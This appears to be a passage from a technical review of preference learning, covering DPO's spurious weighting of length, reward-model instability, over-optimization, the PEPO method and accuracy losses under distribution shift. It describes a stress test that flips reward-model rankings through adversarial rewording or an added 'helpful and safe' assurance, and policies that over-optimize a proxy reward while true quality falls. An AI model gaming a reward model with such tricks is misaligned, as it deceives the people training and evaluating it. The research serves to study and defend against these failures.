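Most real datasets contain some pairs in which the better response is shorter. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, asked whether unlimited data of this kind would solve the problem. They analysed DPO for policies whose log-probabilities are weighted sums of fixed features, and simplified the loss by assuming small margins. With one feature for quality and one for length, their solution gives length a weight proportional to

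$$\mu_s - \frac{\Sigma_{cs}}{\Sigma_{cc}}\,\mu_c.$$

Here $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$ are the preferred response's average leads in quality and length. $\Sigma_{cs}$ is the average product of the two differences, and $\Sigma_{cc}$ is the average squared difference in quality. The weight is zero only if the preferred response's average lead in length is exactly what the correlation between length and quality would produce.

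Suppose the better response wins 55% of comparisons and is longer in 75% of pairs. If the longer response wins 52.5% of the time, length gets no weight. If it wins 55% of the time, length gets as much weight as quality.

Moya and colleagues prove that the weight is nonzero except in special cases, and that more data from the same distribution doesn't remove it. For one important special case, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) show in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that DPO with unlimited Bradley–Terry data recovers the true reward whenever the policy can represent it. So if annotators judge only quality, and the policy's features capture quality completely, length should end up with no weight. Length gets weight when annotators reward length itself, or when it stands in for some part of quality that the features miss.

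One remedy is to add ties to the training data. A tie is a pair of equally good responses that differ in a feature such as length, with the winner chosen at random. Any weight the model puts on length raises its loss on these pairs. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, found that a tie has no effect if the policy already gives both responses the same implicit reward. Choosing the ties with the largest margins between the two rewards reduced reliance on irrelevant features about as much as a larger random selection did.

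The builder still has to know which features are irrelevant. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites experiments in which two methods of reducing the influence of length also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer response.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) showed in *Helping or Herding?* that real preference data also do not determine a unique reward function. They pretrained five T5 language models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times on the same preference data. The resulting 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data. At 3 billion parameters, they averaged 71.4% on summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

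The researchers then had the reward models choose the best of 16 new responses. At every size tested, two models from different pretraining runs chose differently more than half the time. Some disagreement is inevitable when several responses are about equally good. But models from other pretraining runs also gave the chosen responses significantly lower scores than the model that chose them, and this gap persisted in larger models. Pretraining therefore affects which of the possible rewards a model learns, and fine-tuning may distort the representations that pretraining produced.

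### Preferences that flip when the wording changes

*Preference Instability in Reward Models*, a 2026 study, looked for rewordings that change which of two responses a reward model scores higher. The researchers started with pairs that the model had ordered correctly and identified the five tokens in each response that most influenced the scores. They then instructed GPT-4o to reword the text at those positions without changing the meaning. They repeated this up to 15 times, stopping if the order flipped.

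In one example, a user says that they feel much better when drunk. The preferred response suggests deep breathing as an alternative, and the rejected one expresses pleasure that the user enjoys drinking. After both responses were lightly reworded, the reward model scored the rejected one higher.

In another test, the researchers added a sentence to each response. The preferred one got a warning that it might be harmful or misleading, and the rejected one got an assurance that it was helpful and safe. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) gives these results for harmlessness pairs from HH-RLHF:

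| Reward model | Correct before any change | Correct pairs flipped by rewording | Correct pairs flipped by an added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 61.9% | 41.0% | 36.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B | 63.8% | 37.8% | 33.1% |
| Beaver-7B | 53.0% | 53.2% | 76.0% |

The rewording figures measure how often a deliberate search finds a flip. Ordinary rewording would probably cause far fewer flips. The added sentences are weaker evidence, because a warning that a response may be harmful changes the response's content as well as its wording.

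In a second dataset, built from TruthfulQA, rewording flipped the three models' rankings of 60–64% of the pairs they had ranked correctly. But before rewording, their rankings matched only 14–28% of the labels, far below the 50% expected from guessing. An automatic measure of similarity to a reference answer determined which responses were labeled worse, so some of the labels may be wrong.

To look for a cause, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's internal activations as thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. For the Llama-based model, a classifier using these features distinguished flipped pairs from the originals with 94.6% accuracy, compared with 50.9% for a classifier using the raw activations. The researchers concluded that reward models rely on brittle features, which predict preferences in training but change when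 the wording changes.

Attempts to repair the model give this explanation only limited support. Suppressing the 200 most affected features restored the correct order in 29.5% of the reworded pairs, but it also reversed 14.2% of the unmodified pairs that the model had ordered correctly. A learned correction restored the correct order in 20.5% of the reworded pairs. The experiments showed that the flips occur, but the claim that a small set of features causes most of them is still a conjecture.

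### A limited policy has to compromise

A policy may also be unable to represent the true reward, even if the data determine it. Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO then produces a compromise that weights each kind of comparison in proportion to how often it appears in the data.

Their example has three responses with true scores of 1, 2 and 0. These could be replies to the stressed worker that offer practical steps, practical steps with some comfort, and comfort alone, in that order. The policy has one adjustable parameter, so its implicit rewards for the three replies must be $t$, $-t$ and 0, in the same order. Comparisons between practical steps and comfort alone fit best at $t = 1$. Comparisons of either one with the best reply fit best at a negative $t$.

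When the dataset has equal numbers of all three kinds of comparison, DPO settles at about $t = -0.43$, and the best reply ranks first. Once comparisons of practical steps with comfort alone outnumber each of the other kinds by more than about 3.65 to one, $t$ becomes positive. The second-best reply then becomes the most likely, and the policy's average reward falls below that of the untuned policy. This happens even with unlimited labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

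In a merged dataset, the builders' pairing choices affect these counts. A language model is far more flexible than a policy with one parameter, so the proof shows that such reversals can happen but not that they are common.

### Strong preferences make other predictions unstable

A reward model often has to compare responses that never appeared together in training. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of a preference equal the difference in scores:

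$$\log \frac{P(i \succ j)}{1 - P(i \succ j)} = s_i - s_j.$$

Since $s_1 - s_3 = (s_1 - s_2) + (s_2 - s_3)$, the log-odds of preferring response 1 to response 3 are the log-odds of preferring 1 to 2 plus the log-odds of preferring 2 to 3, so the odds multiply.

Suppose annotators prefer response 1 to response 2 with probability 0.99, which is odds of 99, and prefer 2 to 3 with probability 0.02, which is odds of 0.0204. The model multiplies these to get odds of 2.02 that they prefer 1 to 3, or a probability of 67%. If the second probability is 0.005 instead, the odds fall to 0.50 and the predicted probability to 33%. A change of 1.5 percentage points in one preference therefore reverses the predicted preference between 1 and 3. In 200 comparisons of responses 2 and 3, that change corresponds to response 2 winning once instead of four times.

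The rate of change is

$$\frac{\partial P(1 \succ 3)}{\partial P(2 \succ 3)} = \frac{P(1 \succ 3)\,[1 - P(1 \succ 3)]}{P(2 \succ 3)\,[1 - P(2 \succ 3)]},$$

which is about 11 at the starting point of the example. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, prove that this rate has no upper limit as preferences approach certainty. Their proof covers any model in which the probability is a smooth, increasing and symmetric function of the score difference.

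The instability occurs only when two strong preferences go in opposite directions. If both probabilities are 0.99, the model predicts 0.9999 for the third comparison, and small changes in either one barely affect that prediction. By the researchers' formula, the rate exceeds 2 for about 7% of all combinations of the two probabilities and exceeds 10 for only 0.3%.

Those percentages treat all combinations as equally likely, but some reward models produce many extreme predictions. Xu and Kankanhalli ran two models on the 8,552 test pairs of HH-RLHF. Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward gave a probability below 10% or of at least 90% on 57% of the pairs, while an older and smaller OpenAssistant model did so on 18%. In at least a quarter of the pairs where Nemotron gave one response a probability above 95%, the annotators had chosen the other.

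The researchers also tested the effect on language models. They wrote training sets about dogs, cats and birds in which the first animal was preferred to the second in 99% of the labels. The share of labels in which the second was preferred to the third varied across the sets from 0% to 100%, in steps of five percentage points. No pair compared the first with the third. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each set with DPO, then asked each tuned model 200 times whether it preferred the first animal or the third.

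The share of answers favouring the first animal jumped from near 0 to near 1 after comparatively small changes in the training labels. When the researchers replaced the 99% preference with an even split, the share changed much more gradually. A second model, Zephyr-7B-alpha, also showed sudden jumps.

The results only partly match the theory. The formula predicts a share of 0 when nobody prefers the second animal to the third and 0.84 when 5% do, so almost all of the jump should come in the first step. Some of the large changes came at other steps, which the researchers attribute to the models' existing biases and to optimisation difficulties. DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ also exaggerates preferences in sampled answers, which may have made the jumps steeper. The mathematical result is proved, and the experiment shows that tuned models can behave similarly, but neither measures how often this causes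 errors on ordinary prompts.

### The DPO loss never stops favouring a larger margin

Training can create extreme preferences even where annotators have only mild ones. For a pair with margin $m$, the DPO loss and its slope are

$$\ell(m) = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad \frac{d\ell}{dm} = -\sigma(-m).$$

A larger margin always lowers the loss, so no finite margin minimises it. Opposing labels on the same pair would create a minimum, as in the earlier example of divided annotators. But many datasets have only one label per pair, so a pair that would divide annotators 60 to 40 looks the same as one they would all agree on.

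Improvements in the loss soon become tiny, while changes to the policy remain large. Raising the margin from 3 to 5 lowers the loss from 0.049 to 0.007, but with $\beta = 0.1$ it multiplies the odds of the preferred response against the rejected one by $e^{20}$, about 485 million. Unlike RLHF, DPO has no separate KL penalty term. For one-sided labels, $\beta$ affects how fast the policy moves but does not stop it.

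This argument assumes that each pair's margin can be adjusted freely. In a real model, all pairs share the same parameters, and training usually ends after a few passes through the data. How far margins grow therefore depends on the model, the learning rate and the length of training. Some later objectives remove the problem by giving each pair a finite target margin.

A growing margin doesn't guarantee that the preferred response becomes more likely, either. In the earlier example, the reference model gave the comforting reply a log-probability of −70 and the practical one −55. Suppose tuning lowers these to −75 and −90. The implicit rewards are then −0.5 and −3.5, so the margin is 3 and the loss is low, but both replies are less likely than before tuning. The lost probability has gone to other responses, which the annotators may never have seen. Gopalan and colleagues cite experiments in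 which DPO lowered the probability of preferred responses.

### Tuning moves the policy beyond its data

Coverage describes how well the training responses represent those that a policy writes. One measure of it uses the same squared probability ratio as the earlier bound on reward error, but averages it over prompts instead of taking the worst one. For a policy $\pi$ and training responses drawn from a distribution $\pi_{\mathrm{data}}$, it is

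$$C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_y \frac{\pi(y \mid x)^2}{\pi_{\mathrm{data}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Higher values mean worse coverage. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, which make up 4%, 93% and 3% of the training responses. A policy that always gives the second has a value of 1.08, while one that always gives the third has a value of 33.

The third response would appear in only about 6% of randomly drawn pairs. If it won most of these by luck, its estimated reward would be too high, and tuning would make the model more likely to produce it. Errors like this are one cause of over-optimization, in which a policy keeps improving on the training objective but the quality of its responses stalls or falls.

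A KL penalty offers only partial protection because, as Eisenstein and colleagues point out, the labelled responses often came from models other than the initial model. The policy can therefore stay close to the initial model and still produce responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. DPO has a related weakness. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that its implicit reward is poorly calibrated for responses that the reference model gives a low probability, and undefined where that probability is zero.

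In Eisenstein's experiments, the 25 reward models' rankings of the policy's responses increasingly diverged during reinforcement learning, especially under a weak penalty. Averaging several models' scores, or combining them more cautiously, reduced over-optimization but did not eliminate it, because the models shared some errors. For instance, assistants tuned for helpfulness still overused formulaic answer formats.

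The theory for DPO is less settled. Existing guarantees depend on the largest value of $C(\pi)$ over all possible policies, including undesirable ones. In the example with three responses, that value is 33, even though the data cover the most common response very well. This makes the guarantee weak, but it doesn't prove that DPO fails. Gopalan and colleagues note that an earlier counterexample showed a bad policy whose implicit reward is nearly correct, but left open whether DPO would ever produce that policy. Their own example of a reversed preference does not require a gap in coverage.

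### What PEPO proves

Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, propose Pessimistic Ensemble-based Preference Optimization (PEPO). It divides the preference pairs into $L$ equal parts and trains a separate policy on each with a modified DPO loss. The final policy gives each response the lowest probability that any of these policies gives it, after a correction for each prompt, and rescales the results to add up to one, so a response can be likely only if every policy makes it likely.

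The modified loss also makes each member's margin estimates more conservative. In the theoretical version, it lowers the estimated margin as if the preferred response had lost two more comparisons. For a response that won 8 of 10 comparisons, the log-odds fall from 1.39 to 0.69. The analysis also puts a fixed limit on the size of any margin, which rules out the endless growth possible under ordinary DPO.

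Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's true average reward minus its KL penalty. The main theorem compares PEPO's policy with any other policy $\pi^*$. Leaving out logarithmic factors and some terms in the reward range $R$, one version of the bound is

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{PEPO}}) \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{\frac{C(\pi^*)\, e^{R}\, |\mathcal{X}|\, |\mathcal{A}|^2}{N}},$$

where $|\mathcal{X}|$ is the number of possible prompts, $|\mathcal{A}|$ the number of possible responses and $N$ the number of preference pairs. The bound depends on coverage of the comparison policy alone. If the data cover a good policy well, PEPO will do nearly as well as that policy once $N$ is large enough, however poorly the data cover bad responses.

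The proof first shows that, with enough members, the lowest estimate of a response's advantage over the training responses is very unlikely to exceed the true advantage. A poorly covered response therefore can't win because of an overestimate, and only errors on the responses of $\pi^*$ matter. Finally, the proof shows that these errors shrink as the data grow.

Earlier methods with similar guarantees, such as $\chi^2$PO, require the reference model to match the source of the training responses, or at least require that source to be known. PEPO requires neither, which is an advantage on merged datasets. Some of UltraFeedback's responses, for example, came from GPT-4, and developers of other models can't compute its probabilities. Barla and colleagues compared the two methods on an artificial problem in which the best response was common in the data but rare under the reference model. $\chi^2$PO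 treated the high estimate for that response as unreliable and chose a worse one, while PEPO found the best response once it had enough data.

The theorem holds only in the tabular case, where prompts and responses come from a finite list and the method learns about each separately. For language models, the bound is far too loose to be informative, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{450}$ possible responses of 100 tokens. Even for one prompt and three responses, the theorem requires 19 ensemble members for 95% confidence, whereas the main experiments worked best with two or three. The theorem also doesn't cover the version tested in those experiments, which combined the members' probabilities token by token because the exact method was slower.

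The experimental results are nevertheless encouraging. Barla and colleagues tuned several models on UltraFeedback and measured how often an automatic judge preferred their answers to those of the untuned model on AlpacaEval 2, a set of general instructions. With DPO, the win rate rose over the first few passes through the data and then dropped considerably. With PEPO, it rose and levelled off. Each method's best win rates were:

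| Model | PEPO | $\chi^2$PO | DPO with added supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

Stopping DPO early would be an alternative, but the loss on held-out pairs was a poor guide to when to stop. The checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss had a lower win rate than DPO reached at other points in training.

PEPO's ensemble members all start from the same pretrained model, so voting can't remove an error they all inherit from it. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward-model ensembles with shared pretraining generalised less well than those whose members were pretrained separately. The theorem also assumes that prompts come from the same distribution as the training prompts, and that one Bradley–Terry reward describes everyone's preferences. It therefore applies to responses that the data cover poorly, but not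 to changes in users, topics or labelling rules.

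## How much accuracy do models lose on another preference dataset?

In three studies that trained reward models on one public preference dataset and tested them on another, the average loss in accuracy was between 5 and 12 percentage points. Individual results range from a gain of 7 points to a loss of 19, and a few models did worse than guessing. Most of the measured losses are smaller than Xu and colleagues suggest when they write that shifts in users' preferences lead to "catastrophic alignment failures in many real-world applications". However, almost all of these figures are pairwise accuracies on public datasets, so they are only indirect evidence about deployed assistants and their users.

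### Measuring the loss against the right baseline

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* has one of the most complete sets of measurements. The researchers took three helpfulness datasets and three harmlessness datasets, trained separate reward models on each, and tested every model on all three datasets in its category. No model saw examples from the other datasets during training. These are the accuracies of Llama 3.1 8B models trained on the datasets' original labels, averaged over three runs:

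| Test dataset | Model trained on it | Models trained on the other two |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 67.8% (Anthropic helpfulness), 71.3% (UltraFeedback) |
| Anthropic helpfulness | 72.6% | 61.0% (HelpSteer3), 64.7% (UltraFeedback) |
| UltraFeedback | 77.3% | 73.5% (HelpSteer3), 71.5% (Anthropic helpfulness) |
| Anthropic harmlessness | 72.5% | 64.9% (PKU-SafeRLHF), 70.2% (RAIL) |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 89.3% | 92.6% (Anthropic harmlessness), 96.5% (RAIL) |
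| RAIL | 91.1% | 90.2% (Anthropic harmlessness), 81.2% (PKU-SafeRLHF) |

The HelpSteer3 model scores 79.3% on its own test set and 61.0% on Anthropic's helpfulness data, a fall of 18 points. But Anthropic's labels are harder to predict, and even the model trained on them reaches only 72.6%. The gap between 61.0% and 72.6%, about 12 points, is therefore a better measure of the loss from the shift. This is still a large loss, about half of the 23 points by which the model trained on Anthropic's data beats random guessing.

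Comparing a model's score on another dataset only with its in-distribution score can also hide a loss or falsely suggest a gain. The model trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data scores 20 points higher on PKU-SafeRLHF than on its own test set, mainly because PKU-SafeRLHF's labels are easier to predict.

Models lost an average of 5.2 points of accuracy compared with a model trained on the test dataset, across all 24 transfers, half with Llama models and half with Qwen models. The average loss was 8.4 points for helpfulness and 2.0 for harmlessness. The harmlessness average is low partly because, on PKU-SafeRLHF, models trained on either of the other two datasets beat the model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself by 3 to 7 points. This happened with both model families, so it is unlikely to be chance, but the study doesn't explain it. On the other two harmlessness test sets, the average loss was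 5.9 points.

All of these transfers stay within one category, which probably makes them easier. The preferred response is usually the longer one in all three helpfulness datasets and the shorter one in all three harmlessness datasets, so even a simple preference for longer or shorter responses carries over. Accuracy can drop much more between categories. The harmlessness model that Siththaranjan and colleagues trained did no better than guessing on helpfulness comparisons.

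### Training on a weaker model's labels

The main experiments in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* test weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. The weak model stands in for human supervisors who can no longer reliably judge a more capable system's answers. The researchers split each training set in half and trained the weak model, a teacher with 1 to 2 billion parameters, on the original labels of one half. The teacher then estimated the probability of each preference in the other half, and the strong model, a student with 8 billion parameters, learned only from those estimates.

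Three metrics compare the student with its teacher. Let $A_s$ and $A_t$ be the student's and the teacher's accuracies, $S$ the dataset that both learned from, and $T$ another dataset:

$$\text{raw gain} = A_s(S) - A_t(S), \qquad \text{out-of-distribution gain} = A_s(T) - A_t(T),$$

$$\text{net transfer} = \text{out-of-distribution gain} - \max\big(0,\; A_t(S) - A_s(S)\big).$$

Net transfer penalises a student that improves on the new dataset but gets worse on the original one. For example, a Llama student was trained on HelpSteer3 with a method that adds a term to encourage confident predictions. It scored 71.9% on HelpSteer3 against its teacher's 74.0%, a raw gain of −2.1 points. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, it scored 61.0% against the teacher's 53.0%, an out-of-distribution gain of 8.1 points. Its net transfer was therefore 5.9.

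Students trained in the standard way beat their teachers by an average of 1.2 points on the original dataset and 2.4 points on the others, and were more accurate than the teacher in 22 of the 24 transfers. The paper's title suggests that gains on the original dataset tend to disappear elsewhere, which these averages do not support. Some individual gains did disappear. A Llama student trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data beat its teacher by 3.1 points on that dataset but only matched it on RAIL.

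A student can also outperform its teacher and still have poor accuracy, because the teacher's accuracy may be poor too. The standard Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 scored only 54.4% on Anthropic's helpfulness data, yet that was 1.5 points higher than its teacher's score.

To find out how much of the loss came from weak labels, the researchers compared each student with a strong model trained on the test dataset's original labels. They split the difference into two parts. One is the loss that a strong model suffers when it learns from the original labels of the wrong dataset, and the other is the extra loss from replacing those labels with the teacher's. For standard students, the average was

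$$6.37 = 5.22 + 1.15.$$

About four-fifths of the loss therefore remains even with the original labels. Better teachers could remove only a small part of it.

### A method that keeps the model close to its pretrained state

The researchers suspected that training on one dataset pulls a model's internal representations towards features peculiar to that dataset. Their remedy, ANCHOR, keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained model and penalises the student for moving away from it:

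$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{labels}} + \lambda\, D.$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{labels}}$ is the usual loss on the teacher's labels. $D$ is the mean squared difference between the two models' final-layer activations over the tokens of a response, summed over the two responses in a pair. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 0.0001 because stronger penalties left the student too little freedom to learn the preferences.

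ANCHOR reduced the average accuracy loss from 6.4 to 5.5 points. Almost all of the improvement came from reducing the harm from weak labels from 1.15 points to 0.23. ANCHOR was less accurate than standard training in about a quarter of the transfers. For instance, a Llama student trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data and tested on HelpSteer3 scored 66.3% with ANCHOR and 68.9% without it.

In one transfer, from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic's helpfulness data, ANCHOR's Qwen student scored 56.8%, below its weak teacher's 59.4%. Changing the strength of the penalty or the layer it applied to did not help. A strong Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3's original labels scored 58.4%, also below the teacher, so weak labels can't be the whole explanation. The two datasets may reflect different preferences.

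The evidence for representation drift as the proposed cause is suggestive. ANCHOR's activations stayed closer to the pretrained model's, and a simple classifier trained on them predicted preferences more accurately on all three helpfulness datasets. An older technique, penalizing changes to the model's weights, also improved transfer. It beat ANCHOR on UltraFeedback but did worse on Anthropic's data. The researchers acknowledge that their experiments don't establish drift as the only cause.

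A small test indicates that the accuracy losses matter when a reward model chooses among answers. Reward models had to pick the best of four responses to UltraFeedback prompts, where guessing would succeed 25% of the time. A standard student picked the best response 53.6% of the time when trained on UltraFeedback and 45.2% when trained on HelpSteer3.

### Larger losses in other studies

Transfers between more different datasets can cost more. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trained reward models on HH-RLHF, Skywork-Reward-Preference-80K and UltraFeedback, and tested each on held-out pairs from all three:

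| Test dataset | Trained on HH-RLHF | Trained on Skywork | Trained on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 72.2% | 61.9% | 58.1% |
| Skywork | 74.0% | 92.6% | 82.6% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.1% | 71.7% | 81.1% |

The Skywork model's accuracy falls 31 points, from 92.6% on its own test set to 61.9% on HH-RLHF, but a model trained on HH-RLHF scores only 10 points higher there. The HH-RLHF model scores slightly higher on Skywork than on its own test set, so comparing its two scores would show no loss. Yet on Skywork it scores 19 points lower than the model trained on that dataset. Part of this 19-point gap may come from accidental regularities in Skywork's data, such as the stray formatting token described earlier.

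Nikulkov designed a reward model that he calls temporally coherent. An ordinary reward model is trained only on its score at the end of a response, while this one is also trained so that its score at every earlier token predicts the final score. The change made little difference to transfer overall. Accuracy fell by an average of 11.6 points on another dataset, compared with 12.1 for ordinary reward models. The change raised accuracy by 3.7 points for models trained on Skywork and tested on UltraFeedback, but lowered it by 1.6 points for models trained on UltraFeedback and tested on HH-RLHF.

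Lin and colleagues also published enough detail to calculate losses against a model trained on the test dataset. Their figures for Gemma 2B models trained on Chatbot Arena, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback are similar:

| Study | Transfers | Average loss (points) | Largest loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, original labels | 24 | 5.2 | 13.9 |
| Nikulkov, ordinary reward models | 6 | 12.1 | 18.6 |
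| Lin and colleagues, explicit reward models | 6 | 10.1 | 16.3 |
| Lin and colleagues, DPO's implicit reward | 6 | 10.9 | 18.4 |

This way of measuring loss can understate it when the comparison model was trained on a small dataset. On Chatbot Arena pairs, the explicit reward model trained on UltraFeedback scored 74.4% and the one trained on Chatbot Arena scored 74.1%. UltraFeedback has far more training pairs, which may have made up for the distribution shift.

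Some datasets also prepare a model for a given test better than others. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) trained a simple scoring layer on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested all four versions on UltraFeedback. The underlying language model stayed fixed, so differences in accuracy came from the preference data. The size of the learned margins explained only part of those differences. Accuracy also depended on how well the comparisons in the training data covered those in the test data, which the researchers call connectivity.

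*RMGAP* uses prompts written to make only one of several responses appropriate, and tests whether reward models rank that response first. The best of 24 models did so 49.27% of the time. This shows that current reward models adapt poorly to stated preferences, but without a comparable in-distribution test, we can't tell how much accuracy, if any, they lost to distribution shift.

### When the implicit reward does worse

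DPO's implicit reward was modestly less accurate than explicit reward models on datasets other than the training set. Lin and colleagues found an average gap of 3 points and a maximum of 7. But with Gemma 2B trained on Chatbot Arena, the implicit reward was about a point more accurate on UltraFeedback and Nectar.

The gap also affected later training. Lin and colleagues repeatedly had a Gemma 2B policy write new responses, used either the explicit reward model or the implicit reward to label them, and applied DPO again. Ordinary DPO had a win rate of 10.1% on AlpacaEval, which compares answers with GPT-4's. Two more rounds raised it to 13.9% with the explicit reward model and 11.1% with the implicit reward.

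*HAF-RM* (2024), which introduces a method for training a reward model and a policy together, reports a far more severe failure. The researchers trained models on one chat or safety dataset and tested them on others in the same category. The accuracy of DPO's implicit reward was close to 50% in nearly every case, which they describe as a complete loss of the ability to model preferences. They attribute this to responses that differ in length or vocabulary from the style the policy learned. DPO does not always fail this badly, since Lin and colleagues' DPO-trained 2B models scored between 52% and 71% on unfamiliar datasets.

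Scores below 50% are more worrying, because the model prefers the wrong response more often than the right one. Lin and colleagues found such scores on the safety questions of *RewardBench*. Their explicit 2B reward model scored 37.7% and the implicit reward scored 33.3% when trained on Chatbot Arena, while an explicit model trained on HH-RLHF scored 74.1%. The low scores would be catastrophic for a model meant to enforce safety rules. The likely cause is that Chatbot Arena's voters dislike refusals. If so, even a model that predicted their votes perfectly would have the same problem.

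### Changing only the prompts or only the responses

Every transfer between datasets changes several things at once. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) separated changes in the prompts from changes in the responses in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They took an OpenAssistant reward model and pairs of English summaries that people had compared. They then machine-translated the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish or German, and kept the original labels.

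They measured calibration as well as accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right 80% of the time on pairs where it gives its choice a probability of 80%. The expected calibration error sorts predictions into ten bands by confidence and averages the difference between confidence and accuracy:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{10} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\text{confidence}_m - \text{accuracy}_m\big|,$$

where $n_m$ of the $N$ pairs fall into band $m$. Averaged over the three languages, the results were:

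| What was translated | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Prompts | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| Responses | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Both | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the responses lowered accuracy more than three times as much as translating the prompts did, and it also made the model overconfident. Machine translation can introduce mistakes that change which summary is better, so some of the lost accuracy may come from labels that are no longer correct. The experiment also used only one reward model, which is old and small by current standards.

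LeVine and colleagues then varied the size of the shift by randomly inserting, deleting and replacing words. Changes to responses again mattered more than changes to prompts, and even completely random prompts reduced accuracy less than the researchers had expected. When they changed a small share of the words in the responses, accuracy fell faster than confidence. When they changed most of the words, confidence fell too, and calibration became better than on the original text. This better calibration is of little use, since the model can barely choose between the responses.

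They also tried to detect shifted pairs from the scores alone, using a formula that gives a higher value when both responses have low scores:

$$-\log\big(e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}\big).$$

Given one translated and one original pair, this value was higher for the translated pair 73% of the time when only the responses had changed and 63% of the time when only the prompts had. Guessing would give 50%. The results may be weak partly because the formula depends on absolute scores, which preference pairs do not determine.

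In the experiments described earlier, Lin and colleagues also tested new prompts and new responses separately. The implicit reward was less accurate than the explicit reward model under both kinds of shift.

In *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of training prompts on policies. They built one preference dataset from real users' prompts and another from synthetic prompts. The same Llama 3 8B model generated the responses for both, and the same large reward model scored responses in training and testing. They then tuned the 8B model on each dataset and measured how often the reward model scored its answers above the untuned model's.

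On new prompts from the same collection as the real training prompts, the policy trained on real prompts won 70.5% of the time and the policy trained on synthetic prompts won 67.3%. On AlpacaEval prompts, which neither dataset contained, the policy trained on synthetic prompts did better, winning 73.3% of the time against 71.6%. The confidence intervals for the AlpacaEval win rates overlap, but the judge also scored the policy trained on synthetic prompts higher on average. Changing the prompts alone thus had only a small effect.

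Sun and colleagues found much larger losses when policies trained on new responses they had generated themselves. When the judge scored these responses, the best method reached a win rate of 78.6% with the 8B model and 85.7% with a 70B model. With a reward model trained on the judge's preferences instead, the win rates fell to 57.3% and 52.9%. During training, the reward model's scores kept rising while the judge's scores fell. Some of the loss comes from errors that the reward model would also have made on familiar responses. But DPO reached 70.5% and 81.7% using the same preference data, so the data was sufficient to train much better policies.

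### Does preference tuning generalise worse than supervised training?

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared RLHF with supervised training on example answers. Policies trained with RLHF generalised better to out-of-distribution inputs, though their answers were less varied. This is evidence against the idea that RLHF makes models unusually brittle, even if they lose accuracy on new data. The comparison doesn't measure how much accuracy either method loses to a shift.

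Later work suggests that the training data may matter as much as the method. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) found that supervised training could match or exceed reinforcement learning on new tasks when given suitable data, such as varied prompts and written-out reasoning. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) supports this by proving, in a simplified setting, that supervised training has a very low error on new problems if its examples used the required solution methods often enough. Both papers study problem solving, where answers can be checked, so their conclusions may not hold for preferences.

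*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) compares five training objectives for preference tuning. Pseudo-labelling, in which a model supplies the preference labels for examples from the new domain, was the most effective way to reduce the drop in performance from the shift, but it made the policy's answers much more alike.

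## How do objectives guard against any distribution near the training data?

Ordinary preference tuning minimises the average loss on the training pairs. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) instead minimises the highest average loss over an ambiguity set, which is a set of distributions near the training data. Developers don't need to know which users, prompts or tastes will change, only roughly how large a change to prepare for. Most versions give more weight to training pairs with high losses, so they can't prepare a model for pairs unlike any in the dataset.

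### A game against an adversary

DRO is much older than language models. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace it to Herbert Scarf's 1958 work on a seller who must order stock knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Applied to preference tuning, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim Q}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big],$$

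where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $z$ for a preference pair, $\ell$ for its loss and $\mathcal{U}$ for the ambiguity set. One can think of this as a game. An imaginary adversary picks the distribution in $\mathcal{U}$ on which the current model has the highest average loss, and the learner adjusts the model to lower that loss. The two steps then repeat.

If the trained model's worst-case loss is 0.2, its average loss is at most 0.2 on every distribution in the set. A pair that the model orders wrongly has a loss of at least 0.69, so the model's pairwise accuracy is at least 71% on all of these distributions. A worst-case loss above 0.69 gives no guarantee about accuracy. Whatever its value, the worst-case loss gives no guarantee for distributions outside the set.

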